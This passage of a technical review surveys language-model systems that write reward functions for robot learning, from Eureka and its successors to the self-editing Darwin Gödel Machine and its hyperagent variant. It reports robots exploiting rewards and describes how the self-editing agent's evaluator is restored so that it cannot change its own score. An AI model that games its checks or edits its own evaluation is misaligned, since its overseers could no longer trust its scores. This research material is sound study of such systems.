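Yang and colleagues argue that Eureka uses the language model both to choose the terms of a reward and to set its numbers, and that the model is bad at setting the numbers. In one of their runs, Eureka's first reward for a running humanoid had a normalised score of 2.27. The next three rounds kept the same two terms, changed only the numbers, and scored 0.41, 0.03 and 0.13.

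The code suggests why. One term rewarded forward speed, and the other gave a reward of up to 1 for matching the speed of the other simulated robots. The model cut the weight on forward speed from 1.0 to 0.1, so robots that all stood still received most of the available reward. Yang and colleagues found that scores fell between rounds in 23% of cases on Isaac Gym, and in three quarters of those cases the model had changed only numbers in the code.

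Their system, URDP, leaves the terms to the language model and gives the numbers to Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the settings θ tried so far and their scores, and uses it to predict the score f(θ) of settings not yet tried. It then tries the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, y*:

EI(θ) = E[max(0, f(θ) − y*)].

URDP also compares the text and meaning of the candidate rewards and trains on only one from each group of near-duplicates. In one batch from Eureka, two of the 16 rewards for a running ant differed only in their variable names and got the same score. URDP also gives each reward term an uncertainty equal to 1 minus the share of candidates that contain an equivalent term, so a term in 12 of 16 candidates has an uncertainty of 0.25. For rarer terms, the optimiser stays closer to the best known settings. Candidates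 with rare terms are also supposed to get more rounds of tuning, but the published pseudocode divides by the uncertainty, which would give them fewer.

With the same number of trained policies, URDP succeeded on 67.5% of Dexterity runs and Eureka on 46.6%. On Isaac Gym, URDP's normalised score was 3.42 and Eureka's was 1.61, but more than three quarters of that gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet. Eureka nearly caught up when it could train more policies, averaging 67% success on Dexterity with 80 policies per task instead of 58. URDP's main benefit is therefore that it needs to train fewer policies. The saving was largest on a third suite, ManiSkill2, where URDP needed 32 policies and Eureka needed 99.

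It is less clear how much the numerical tuning itself contributes. In a published example with a robot hand, tuning raised the normalised score from 0.93 to 1.17. The optimiser changed two numbers. One doesn't appear in any formula, and the other rose from 1 to 1.11 in a term worth at most 1, next to a bonus of 100 for success. Most of that gain seems more likely to have come from luck in training. Yang and colleagues have broader evidence that the tuning helps, since replacing the optimiser with the language model gave worse results on the six tasks they show.

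### Choosing which variables to use

*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao et al., 2025) addresses Eureka's short memory. A reward uses only some of the simulator's variables, such as the positions of the fingertips or the speed of an object. The system keeps a table that records, for each variable, how many rewards have used it and how much credit it has earned from their success. If a reward with three variables leads to 60% success, each variable gets a credit of 0.2. The prompt encourages the model to try variables that have high credit but have rarely been used.

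The table summarises the whole search in a small, constant amount of text. Credit assignment is crude, because a variable that had no effect gets as much credit as the one that made the reward work.

The search also alternates between picking new variables in odd rounds and keeping the variables but changing the formulas in even rounds. If success is below a threshold, the search goes back to picking variables, and the prompt leaves out most of the old code so that the model doesn't copy a poor solution. Before the search starts, GPT-4 rewrites the task description in a separate conversation to match the success formula. This should help with mislabelled tasks such as DoorOpenInward, but on its own it made only a marginal difference.

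With Eureka's budget of five rounds of 16, the new system did better than Eureka on nine of the 20 Dexterity tasks, equally well on five and worse on six. That is weak evidence of an improvement, because a split at least as uneven as nine to six would occur about 61% of the time if the two systems were equally good.

### Working without a success measure

The methods so far require someone to supply a formula for success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to remove that requirement. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a written description of the robot and the task. In each round, it writes eight reward functions, trains a policy on each, and records what the robots do. The language model then proposes a performance measure and writes code to compute it and rank the candidates. It does this three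 times, and the resulting judges choose each round's winner by majority vote.

The system doesn't need source code either, but people still have to describe the robot accurately. Cardenoso and Caarls wrote their descriptions partly from the simulator's source code.

LEARN-Opt and Eureka were each run ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Each system's average result was worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. The best of ten LEARN-Opt rewards beat the default at balancing a pole, making a simulated ant run, and opening a cabinet, where Eureka failed almost completely. On the other two tasks, hovering and making a simulated humanoid run, Eureka's best reward was slightly ahead.

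LEARN-Opt therefore roughly matched Eureka with less information, but its best-of-ten result still depends on a measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best reward using formulas they had written themselves, and reported its score on the same training runs they had used to pick it. A user without such formulas would have ten rewards, most of them probably worse than the default, and no tested way to choose among them.

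### Remembering more of the search

Gao and colleagues' system, RF-Agent, keeps every reward it has tried in a tree, where each branch is a line of successive revisions. To decide what to revise next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches with high scores but adds a bonus for those it has rarely visited. The model then gets one of five instructions:

- change the terms of the reward;
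- change its numbers;
- combine it with other high-scoring rewards;
- reason about the series of revisions that led to it;
- write something different from what is already in the tree.

On seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 candidates per task and GPT-4o as the language model, RF-Agent averaged a normalised score of 2.68, compared with 2.00 for Eureka. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63, which puts Eureka well below the human rewards.

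Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, store pieces of rewards instead of whole ones. Their system keeps a pool of modules, each with a name, a list of inputs, a description and a few lines of code. One module might pay for speed and another for keeping the torso level. The reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool:

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a).

In each round, the model writes three altered versions of the pool by adding, deleting, modifying or replacing modules, and the system trains a policy on a reward from each. It discards any version that scores too far below the best so far and merges the rest. Suppose the best score so far is 0.55, the margin is 0.05, and the new versions score 0.60, 0.42 and 0.58. The system discards the second and merges the other two into a pool with all their modules. Where both have a module with the same name, it keeps the one from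 the higher-scoring version. If it discards all three, it goes back to the previous pool, so later rounds don't build on a bad one, as they can in Eureka.

Half of the information for the weights comes from the language model's assessment of each module, and the other half from the correlation between the module's value and the task score during training. This correlation is an imperfect guide, because the value of a module for staying upright will rise with the score in almost any robot learning to walk, whether or not the module helped.

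Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 80 trained policies per task for each system. MLREF's average was 25.2% above the better of the other two on the seven Isaac Gym tasks and 6.6% above on the ten Dexterity tasks. However, Eureka had the best result on eight of the 17 tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three.

Much of the difference comes from the cabinet task. The human reward for it is barely better than the sparse one (0.11 against 0.04), so normalising divides by 0.07 and gives MLREF a score of about 13.7 for a success rate of nearly 100%. Without that task, the Isaac Gym averages are 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. MLREF is much better at opening the cabinet, where Eureka succeeded 40% of the time, but the results don't show a general advantage over Eureka, a three-year-old search loop.

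Removing the pool reduced MLREF's performance to 73% of the full system's, averaged over three tasks. Nearly all of that loss came from the block-stacking task, where success fell from 31% to 9%. The full system's results on that task varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

### Search cost and the choice of language model

All of these systems pay for their rewards by training policies, and they pay again for every new task.

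| System | Language model | Policies trained per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka | GPT-4 | 80 per search, five searches |
| URDP | DeepSeek-V3 | 32 to 58 on average, depending on the suite |
| Heng and colleagues' system | GPT-4 | 80 |
| LEARN-Opt | GPT-4.1 nano | About 40 per search, ten searches |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | 80 on Isaac Gym, 512 on Dexterity |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 per search, three searches |

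One Eureka search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Running five searches on each of 29 tasks requires training up to 11,600 policies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tree search finds better rewards but does not reduce the number of training runs. URDP offers the clearest reduction because it identifies some candidates as redundant before training on them.

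A better language model seems to help at least as much as a better search. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, moving Eureka from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised its score from 0.63 to 2.00, while switching to RF-Agent with the smaller model raised it only to 1.70. When Liu and colleagues replaced MLREF's 2026 model with GPT-4o, performance fell to 41% of its full level, a bigger drop than from removing any one of MLREF's mechanisms. These results make it hard to credit progress since 2023 to the search procedures. They also fit the equal-budget comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, where only REvolve stood out from the rest.

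### What stays fixed

Each of the six systems uses the same prompts, search loop, feedback format and rule for choosing a winner for every task. Eureka's opening instruction, which tells the model that it is a reward engineer, even appears word for word in the prompts of URDP and RF-Agent. LEARN-Opt writes its own judges for each task, but with a fixed set of prompts.

A fixed procedure is easy to compare with others, bad results on one task can't harm its performance on the next, and a new language model can improve it without any redesign. But it can't use the results of earlier tasks to improve itself. Suppose that on ten tasks in a row the first round fails because the model has written speed terms that are too narrow, as in the example above. Eureka can repair each of those rewards, but each repair takes another round of training. It can't add a line to its first prompt advising the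 model to start with wider terms, so the eleventh task is likely to begin with the same mistake.

At present, people make such changes. Heng and colleagues noticed that their success threshold was too high on some tasks, which kept the model choosing new variables when it should have been improving formulas. They lowered the threshold to 0.1 and reran two of these tasks. The success rate rose to 54% for catching an object and 100% for closing a door, both slightly above Eureka's. The system had all the scores that revealed the problem, but it could not edit the threshold.

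MLREF's pool is a partial exception, because good modules outlast the rewards they first appeared in and later rounds build on them. But the pool starts empty for each task, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a pool from one task helps with another. It might help between similar robots, though a module that reads fingertip positions is no use for a quadruped. Even if the pool carried over, it would only give the next search better modules to start from, because the search would still use the prompts, merging rule and weight formula that Liu and colleagues wrote.

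## Revising rewards from a diagnosis of the robot's behaviour

In HumanoidBench's delivery task, a run succeeds once the package is within 0.1 metres of its destination. Lee and colleagues instructed Eureka to have the humanoid walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. Eureka wrote a reward that trained the humanoid to throw the package instead. Throwing also meets the success criterion, so the success rate did not penalise the reward for departing from the instruction.

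A success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. In PlugCharger, a ManiSkill task, a robot arm must insert a charger into a socket. An arm that never picks up the charger scores 0, and so does one that holds it a centimetre from the socket, though the rewards that trained them need different repairs. Eureka's record of each reward term gives some clues, but it covers only what the terms measure. A throw would show up in it only if the reward included a term for contact.

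### The Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), looks at what the robot did. GPT-5 does all the writing and judging:

1. It splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
2. It writes four reward functions for a ManiSkill task or eight for a HumanoidBench task. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks.
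3. RDA trains a policy on each reward and records three runs of each policy.
4. GPT-5 receives images from each run, along with the values of the reward terms at each step. It describes how the robot handled each subtask, notes anything unnatural, and gives the subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. RDA averages these scores over runs and subtasks, and keeps the reward with the highest average and a summary of its failures.
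6. GPT-5 uses the summary to reword at most one subtask, and then writes a new set of reward functions.

The search runs for five rounds. It doesn't use the benchmark's success test to rank the rewards, but it does get some information from the test, because the prompts call for a large bonus when the robot passes and GPT-5 can see whether the robot earned it.

### From the torso to both hands

Lee and colleagues publish an example revision for the package task. GPT-5 had split the task into seven subtasks, the third of which was to place both hands firmly on the rear face of the box. After training, the humanoid crouched and pushed the box by leaning its upper body against it. GPT-5 scored the second and fourth subtasks 1 and the other five 0.5, an average of 0.64. It noted that the hand-contact term was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40, and concluded that the rewards for moving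 the box had outweighed the reward for using the hands.

GPT-5 then reworded the third subtask. The humanoid now had to plant both palms flat on the box and push through them. The main changes to the code, slightly simplified, were:

```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
box_forward = box_forward_raw * both_hands
progress = progress_raw * both_hands
```

Suppose the left hand has a contact score of 0.6 and the right hand 0. Their average is 0.3, but their minimum is 0, so moving the box now earns nothing from these two terms. If the code added a bonus for hand contact instead of multiplying by the contact score, the humanoid could make up for the missing hand by pushing faster.

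On this task, RDA's alignment rating (GPT-4.1's judgement of how well the behaviour fits the instruction) rose from 0.30 early in the search to 0.68. Eureka's policies scored 0.28, and policies trained on the hand-written reward scored 0.08. RDA's success rate reached 100% within the first two rounds, so a search guided only by success rate would have had nothing left to improve.

The revised code still doesn't measure contact. Each hand's score depends mainly on its distance from the centre of the box's rear face. A palm resting on the box 20 centimetres to the side of the centre scores 0.36, and a hand hovering 20 centimetres behind the centre scores 0.37. A humanoid could therefore go on pushing with its torso while holding its hands near the box. Another round of watching the robot might reveal this.

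The example also seems to combine material from several candidate rewards rather than show the history of a single one. The term names in GPT-5's analysis don't match those in the first reward that Lee and colleagues print.

### Results on 16 tasks

For the comparison with Eureka, Lee and colleagues used the same language model, instructions, training settings and computing budget for both systems. These are the averages in their charts:

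| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse (success only) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On the 12 ManiSkill tasks, RDA's average success rate was only 3 percentage points higher than Eureka's. Only RDA solved PlugCharger, which could by itself raise its average by up to 8 points, so Eureka was probably slightly ahead on the other 11 tasks.

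The two systems differ more clearly on the four HumanoidBench tasks, where RDA's policies followed the instructions better but succeeded less often. With three training seeds per task, each average covers only 12 policies, so one policy always failing instead of always succeeding would be enough to produce a gap about as large as the one in success. The gap in alignment is more than twice as large.

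The alignment ratings look too high. Some are as low as 0.07, which suggests that Lee and colleagues rescaled them from 1–5 to 0–1. RDA's 0.70 would then be an average rating of 3.8. The grading instructions reserve 4 and 5 for runs that achieve the goal, and RDA's humanoids achieved it 42% of the time. To average 3.8, almost every successful run would need a 5 and almost every failed run a 3. It seems more likely that GPT-4.1 rated some of the failures too highly.

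GPT-5's errors also matter because its scores guide the search. Even a model built for robotics can misjudge simple scenes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

### Which parts of the method help

Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on PlugCharger and the package task.

| System | Alignment | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
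| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus starting from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus analysis of the recorded runs | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the improvement in alignment came from analysing the runs, while the subtasks mainly helped the arm insert the charger. These effects are probably larger than on a typical task, because the two test tasks were the only ManiSkill task that Eureka couldn't solve and the one where its robot threw the package.

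Even with diagnosis, the system still had to try many rewards. With a single candidate per round, the full system's success rate on these tasks was 0.20, compared with 0.50 for Eureka with a full set of candidates. It rose to 0.51 with two candidates, 0.90 with four and 1.00 with eight. A full search took 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 hours for a HumanoidBench task.

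RDA also struggled when the reward for an early subtask interfered with a later one. In the basketball task, the humanoid has to catch a ball and then throw it into the basket, but rewards for catching consistently discouraged it from trying to throw.

### Diagnosis from two numbers

A diagnosis can be much cheaper than watching videos. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested a simple kind on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it receives a reward only at the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes code that adds bonuses along the way. An agent trains with these bonuses for 500 episodes, and the system then applies two rules:

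- If the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns of reward hacking.
- If the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the bonuses are too small.

The language model receives any warning, the two numbers, its old code and a fixed list of common mistakes. It can revise the code up to three times, and a new agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes. A third rule was meant to detect stalled learning, but it requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in these short tests.

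Wang and colleagues labelled 49 faulty rewards by hand. In 23 of them the main fault was reward flooding, where small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal about 5% of the time. In 17 others, the language model had made errors about the environment, such as mixing up the codes for actions like "turn left" and "move forward". The other nine were rare or mixed cases, and in only one was a bonus too small.

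One of their DoorKey runs shows a typical repair. The first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step the agent carried the key before opening the door. Holding the key for 50 steps earned more reward than both milestones together, and only 29% of the test episodes succeeded. The model removed the holding bonus in its first revision. After three revisions and full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

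Wang and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to code that tracks the agent's progress through the rooms. But the final version they print only records this progress and does not reward it. Removing the holding bonus and training for longer seem more likely explanations.

| Task | No bonuses | First attempt | After refinement | Hand-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
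| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

These success rates are averages over ten seeds, each with its own generated reward. Extra training doesn't explain the result on DoorKey-8×8, since agents without bonuses reached only 4.7% when trained for as many episodes as the refinement used in total. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five training seeds, differences between the rewards accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, though with a wide margin of error.

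The KeyCorridor result is much less secure. At least half of the seeds reached about 100%, but one reached only 19% and another 50%. Four smaller reruns in the study, with the same settings and three to five seeds each, averaged 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. Pooling all five sets gives an average of about 67%, still well above the first attempts.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback to measure how much of the improvement came from the diagnosis. With only the two numbers, success was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring the standing list of mistakes raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%. Restoring the warnings as well added another 10 and 16 points, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Most of the measurable benefit on KeyCorridor therefore came from general advice, written into the prompt by people, that would apply to any other task of this kind.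 Writing three rewards and keeping the best also did fairly well, at 92.3% and 60.1%.

Refinement didn't help everywhere. In FourRooms, agents did best with no bonuses at all, and agents couldn't solve some tasks with any reward. Refinement also failed on simulated walking and running robots, where the environment has no test for success. The recorded success rate was always 0 while the reward was high, so the system warned of reward hacking in every round and the model removed useful terms. Wang and colleagues then gave these robots a different rule, based on whether the total reward was rising or falling. This ended the false warnings, but the one-legged Hopper still scored only 472, compared with 882 using its standard reward and the same total number of episodes.

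### A task with no formula for success

Some tasks are hard to score with any formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a driver for a racing video game that would win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. (Michel Ma, the first author, is not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.) They compared it with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver whose reward function experts had refined over a long period.

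In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions and the system trains drivers on five of them. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of drivers using video and driving data, and these comparisons determine the best driver. A person then watches that driver and writes comments, which go into the prompt for the next round.

Michel Ma and colleagues ran the whole process ten times and tested each final driver in races against 19 game-controlled cars. A driver counted as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers.

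| Version | Valid drivers | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five drivers per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One driver per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five drivers per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments clearly affected how cleanly the drivers raced. A gap as large as 10 to 3 would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The differences in the last column are too small to distinguish from chance. All the comments came from one of the researchers, who knew the game and the project well, so another user might get worse results.

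Even so, GPT-4.1 agreed with people familiar with the game on 74% of comparisons, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (79%). Its agreement fell to 71% when it had only the driving data and to 63% when it had only the video, so for this model, at least, the driving data were more informative. The same may be true of the numbers in RDA, where the judge sees the reward values as well as the video, but Lee and colleagues' experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

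The system chooses five of the ten rewards to train on by their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which here measures how well each reward agrees with GPT-4.1's earlier comparisons. Michel Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient predicted the better driver reliably only with about 100 comparisons. Each round produced ten comparisons, so this filter probably contributed little.

### What these systems can revise

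All three systems revise reward functions, as Eureka does. RDA also revises its list of subtasks, which is its interpretation of the task. The revised list can be closer to what the user meant by a vague instruction, but it also changes the standard by which RDA judges its own work. Pushing with the torso earned half marks for hand contact under the first wording and might earn none under the second. RDA returns the best reward from any round, so if it compares average scores across rounds, a policy scored against an easier list has an advantage. The final alignment rating avoids this problem because GPT-4.1 judges every policy against the original instruction.

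Like Eureka, these systems cannot revise how they diagnose and repair rewards. In a three-seed test on KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues found that success rose from 71% to 100% when they switched off the reward-hacking warning. The system could not switch off the warning or change its threshold itself.

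## How an agent rewrites its own reward-design procedure

In the KeyCorridor experiments, Wang and colleagues improved their system's reward-design procedure themselves by switching off a misleading warning. A program can also make such improvements. The design Zhang and colleagues use to write rewards began as a way for coding agents to rewrite themselves.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that edits its own source code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic AI systems. For example, it is hard to prove that a tool for running tests will help a coding agent, because a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. The DGM therefore makes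 the change and tests whether it helps.

The agent is a folder of Python code around a language model whose own weights never change. At first it has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. An iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of working agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and a log of its attempt at a benchmark problem. It proposes one improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the kind of request that programmers file when they want a change to some software.
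3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is its child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark problems, and 50 more if it does well enough.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real requests to fix Python software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and added a step in which a model chose the best of several attempts at a problem. These changes also helped when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the search had never used. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

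The archive keeps agents that are worse than their parents, and the best SWE-bench agent descends from two of them. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad edit made later progress harder.

### Why the task had to be coding

In step 3, the parent has to resolve a GitHub issue, which is also what SWE-bench tests. An agent with a higher SWE-bench score is therefore probably better at editing itself. Zhang and colleagues call this link a key assumption, and they have some evidence for it, since progress tapered off quickly when the original agent did all the editing.

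The assumption covers only part of self-improvement, which also requires choosing what to change. The DGM makes that choice using the prompt in step 2, which people wrote and the agent cannot edit, however good it gets at coding. The prompt includes the agent's code, its log, its attempted fix and even the private tests that the agent never saw.

Outside coding, a higher score on a task doesn't necessarily mean an agent is better at editing itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to write better poems but doesn't thereby get better at modifying its own code. Reward design has the same problem, even though a reward function is code. A reward function can be correct Python and still teach a robot to stand still. Writing a good one depends mostly on knowing how the robot will respond to it, and that knowledge is of little use when the agent edits its own code.

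To apply the DGM to robots, Zhang and colleagues had to split the agent into a coding agent, which did the editing, and a task agent, which wrote the rewards. The robot's score therefore measured only the task agent. The prompt in step 2 was still about GitHub issues, and the system did poorly until the researchers rewrote that prompt by hand.

### The first hyperagent

A hyperagent's meta agent can edit itself, including its method for deciding what to change. DGM-H, the version of the DGM that uses hyperagents, drops the fixed prompt in step 2. It did about as well as the DGM on Polyglot, raising its score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, though it started from a weaker agent.

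Zhang and colleagues started with a very simple hyperagent. Its task agent calls a language model once, with a prompt that contains the task's inputs and specifies the answer's format. A few lines of code then extract the answer, which for the robot task is a reward function. Both the task agent and the meta agent use Claude 4.5 Sonnet here.

Judging by the evolved code, the inputs for the robot task are a description of the task, a default reward function and the location of the simulator's code. The task agent, which writes the reward, starts without tools, according to documentation of the released code on Mintlify, a hosting site for software manuals. Its first version therefore can't open the simulator's code and has to guess the name of any variable that the default reward doesn't use.

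The meta agent has the same two kinds of tool as the DGM's first agent. Its whole instruction is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. The program also passes the meta agent the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left, but in the starting code that Mintlify reproduces, the prompt includes neither value, so the model has to search for the results.

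### One iteration of DGM-H

After the system chooses a parent, it starts a fresh container, a sealed-off environment for running code, and rebuilds the parent there by applying all the edits its ancestors made. The parent's meta agent has up to six hours to change the program, including its own code. The system then checks that both halves of the edited program still load.

To test the child's reward writer, the system has it write three reward functions for making a Go2 robot walk forward at a commanded speed, then trains a policy on each. Training uses 4,096 simulated robots at once and 101 policy updates, according to Mintlify. If at least one policy scores above zero, the reward writer produces three more reward functions, and the child's score is the average of all six results. If all three policies score zero, the child's score is zero. This staged evaluation, as Zhang and colleagues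 call it, is meant to avoid spending computing time on agents that don't work. Any child whose code loads then joins the archive with its score, however low.

In plain form, the algorithm is:

```
score the first hyperagent and put it in the archive
repeat for each iteration:
    choose parents from the archive
    for each parent:
        child = copy of the parent, edited by the parent's meta agent
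        score = result of the child's task agent on the training tasks
        if the child's code loads:
            add the child and its score to the archive
return the archive
```

In DGM-H, each parent's own meta agent edits it, so improvements to the meta agent can lead to better edits later. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first meta agent edits every parent. That version can change the reward-design procedure as freely as DGM-H can, but it cannot benefit from changes to the meta agent.

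In the main experiments, each run lasted 100 iterations and covered two tasks, writing rewards and predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. A child that fails the short test on either task is not tested further on either. For example, a child that writes three excellent rewards but gives every paper verdict in an unreadable format gets at most half the robot score it might have earned, because the three rewards it didn't get to write count as zero.

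A run can train up to about 600 policies, compared with 80 for one Eureka search. The aim is also more ambitious, because a run should produce a better way of writing rewards, while Eureka's search produces a reward for one task. In the robot evaluations, the language model uses only about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) for six rewards. Self-modification takes about 33 million tokens per run, and evaluating the paper verdicts takes about 50 million.

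### Choosing a parent

The system chooses parents at random, with probabilities that favour high scores and few children. Let αᵢ be the score of agent i, averaged over the tasks, and let nᵢ be the number of its children that compiled. The calculation starts with a midpoint, the average of the three highest scores in the archive:

α_mid = (sum of the three highest scores) / 3.

It then converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, reduces it for agents that already have children, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

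sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − α_mid)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ.

Suppose the archive holds three agents with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The midpoint is 1.6/3 ≈ 0.533.

| Score | Children | s | h | s × h | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.935 | 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.661 | 1 | 0.661 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.034 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.04 |

The second-best agent is the most likely to be chosen as a parent because it has no children yet. If the best agent also had no children, its probability of being chosen would be 0.57.

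If the second agent now has a child that scores 0.7, the midpoint rises to 0.7 and the new child becomes the most likely to be selected, with a probability of 0.61. The probability is 0.22 for the agent that scored 0.8, 0.16 for the child's parent and 0.01 for the weakest agent. The weakest agent always has a small chance of selection, but it shrinks as the others improve.

The code that Mintlify documents has a milder penalty for children, exp(−(n/8)³). With that formula, the probabilities in the table would be 0.56, 0.42 and 0.02, so the search would return to its best agent much more often.

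Neither version of the formula measures the meta agent. If two hyperagents have identical reward writers, but only one has a meta agent with a useful memory of past results, they get the same score and the same chance of selection, apart from luck. The better meta agent has an advantage only later, if its children score higher and so are more likely to become parents. Selection therefore acts directly on task skill but affects editing skill only through descendants, even though Zhang and colleagues are right that hyperagents don't need the two skills to be the same.

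The DGM's coding problems exposed agents that had lost the ability to edit code, but a robot's walking speed can't reveal that loss. The only direct test of a hyperagent's meta agent is whether its code loads. A hyperagent with a good reward writer could therefore enter the archive with a high score even if its meta agent loads but crashes in use. Since nᵢ counts only children that compile, its failed attempts wouldn't reduce its chance of selection. If the agent that scored 0.6 had this fault, the system would waste about 71% of its selections on it until the archive changed.

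### What the agent can edit

The editable part includes nearly everything that Eureka's designers fixed in advance.

| Component | Editable? | For the robot task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Yes | Advice on variables and reward terms |
| Parsing and error handling | Yes | What to do with an unusable reply |
| Tools, memory and logs | Yes | Letting the reward writer open files |
| Control flow | Yes | How many drafts to write, and whether to retry |
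| Evaluator | No | The formula that scores walking |
| Task data | No | The task descriptions |
| Language model | No | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Number of iterations | No | 100 |
| Parent selection | Not in the main experiments | The formulas above |

The evaluation code and the robot's training settings are in the same folder. The meta agent can edit the files there, but according to Mintlify, the system restores the originals before it saves the child. In the notation of the reward design problem, the learning algorithm L and the score S are therefore fixed, and the agent can affect the score only through the reward R. Zhang and colleagues fixed the evaluator for safety and to keep runs comparable, and they let the agent edit parent selection only in a side experiment.

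Within these limits, a meta agent could in principle give the reward writer a search loop like Eureka's that writes several drafts and compares them. The published changes to the best reward writer don't include such a loop. It still writes a reward in one go and retries when a reply is unusable, and nearly all its improvement is in the prompt.

### How the reward writer changed

The first change in the best reward writer's ancestry added a statement that the model was an expert, an instruction to break the problem into steps, and the retries, none of which was specific to robots.

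Zhang and colleagues call generation 8, the child produced in the eighth iteration, a major breakthrough. Its prompt had a new section listing 11 variables that a reward function could use, such as the robot's velocity, joint positions and previous actions. The section gave each variable's dimensions and warned that joint torques were not available. The initial reward writer had often used variables that didn't exist, so its code failed before training could start. The meta agent could find out which variables existed because, unlike the reward writer, it had tools to read the simulator's code. It also added general advice on the form and size of reward terms.

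The next revision suggests that the list didn't quite eliminate the failures from invented variables, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did. Generations 12 and 13 refined the section and added "critical rules" in capital letters. These banned the torque variable again, along with a variable for the length of a time step, and gave the correct value of 0.02 seconds to use instead. They also banned code that checks whether a variable exists before using it. Such specific rules look like responses to mistakes the model was still making.

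The other main change was a set of templates for reward terms:

- for matching the commanded speed, exp(−error × temperature), with a temperature of 1 to 2 and a weight of 0.8 to 1.0;
- for posture, a penalty for moving the torso away from its usual height of about 0.32 metres, and another for tilting;
- for smoothness, penalties with weights of −0.01 for sudden changes of action, −0.001 for sudden changes of joint speed and −0.0005 for joint speed itself.

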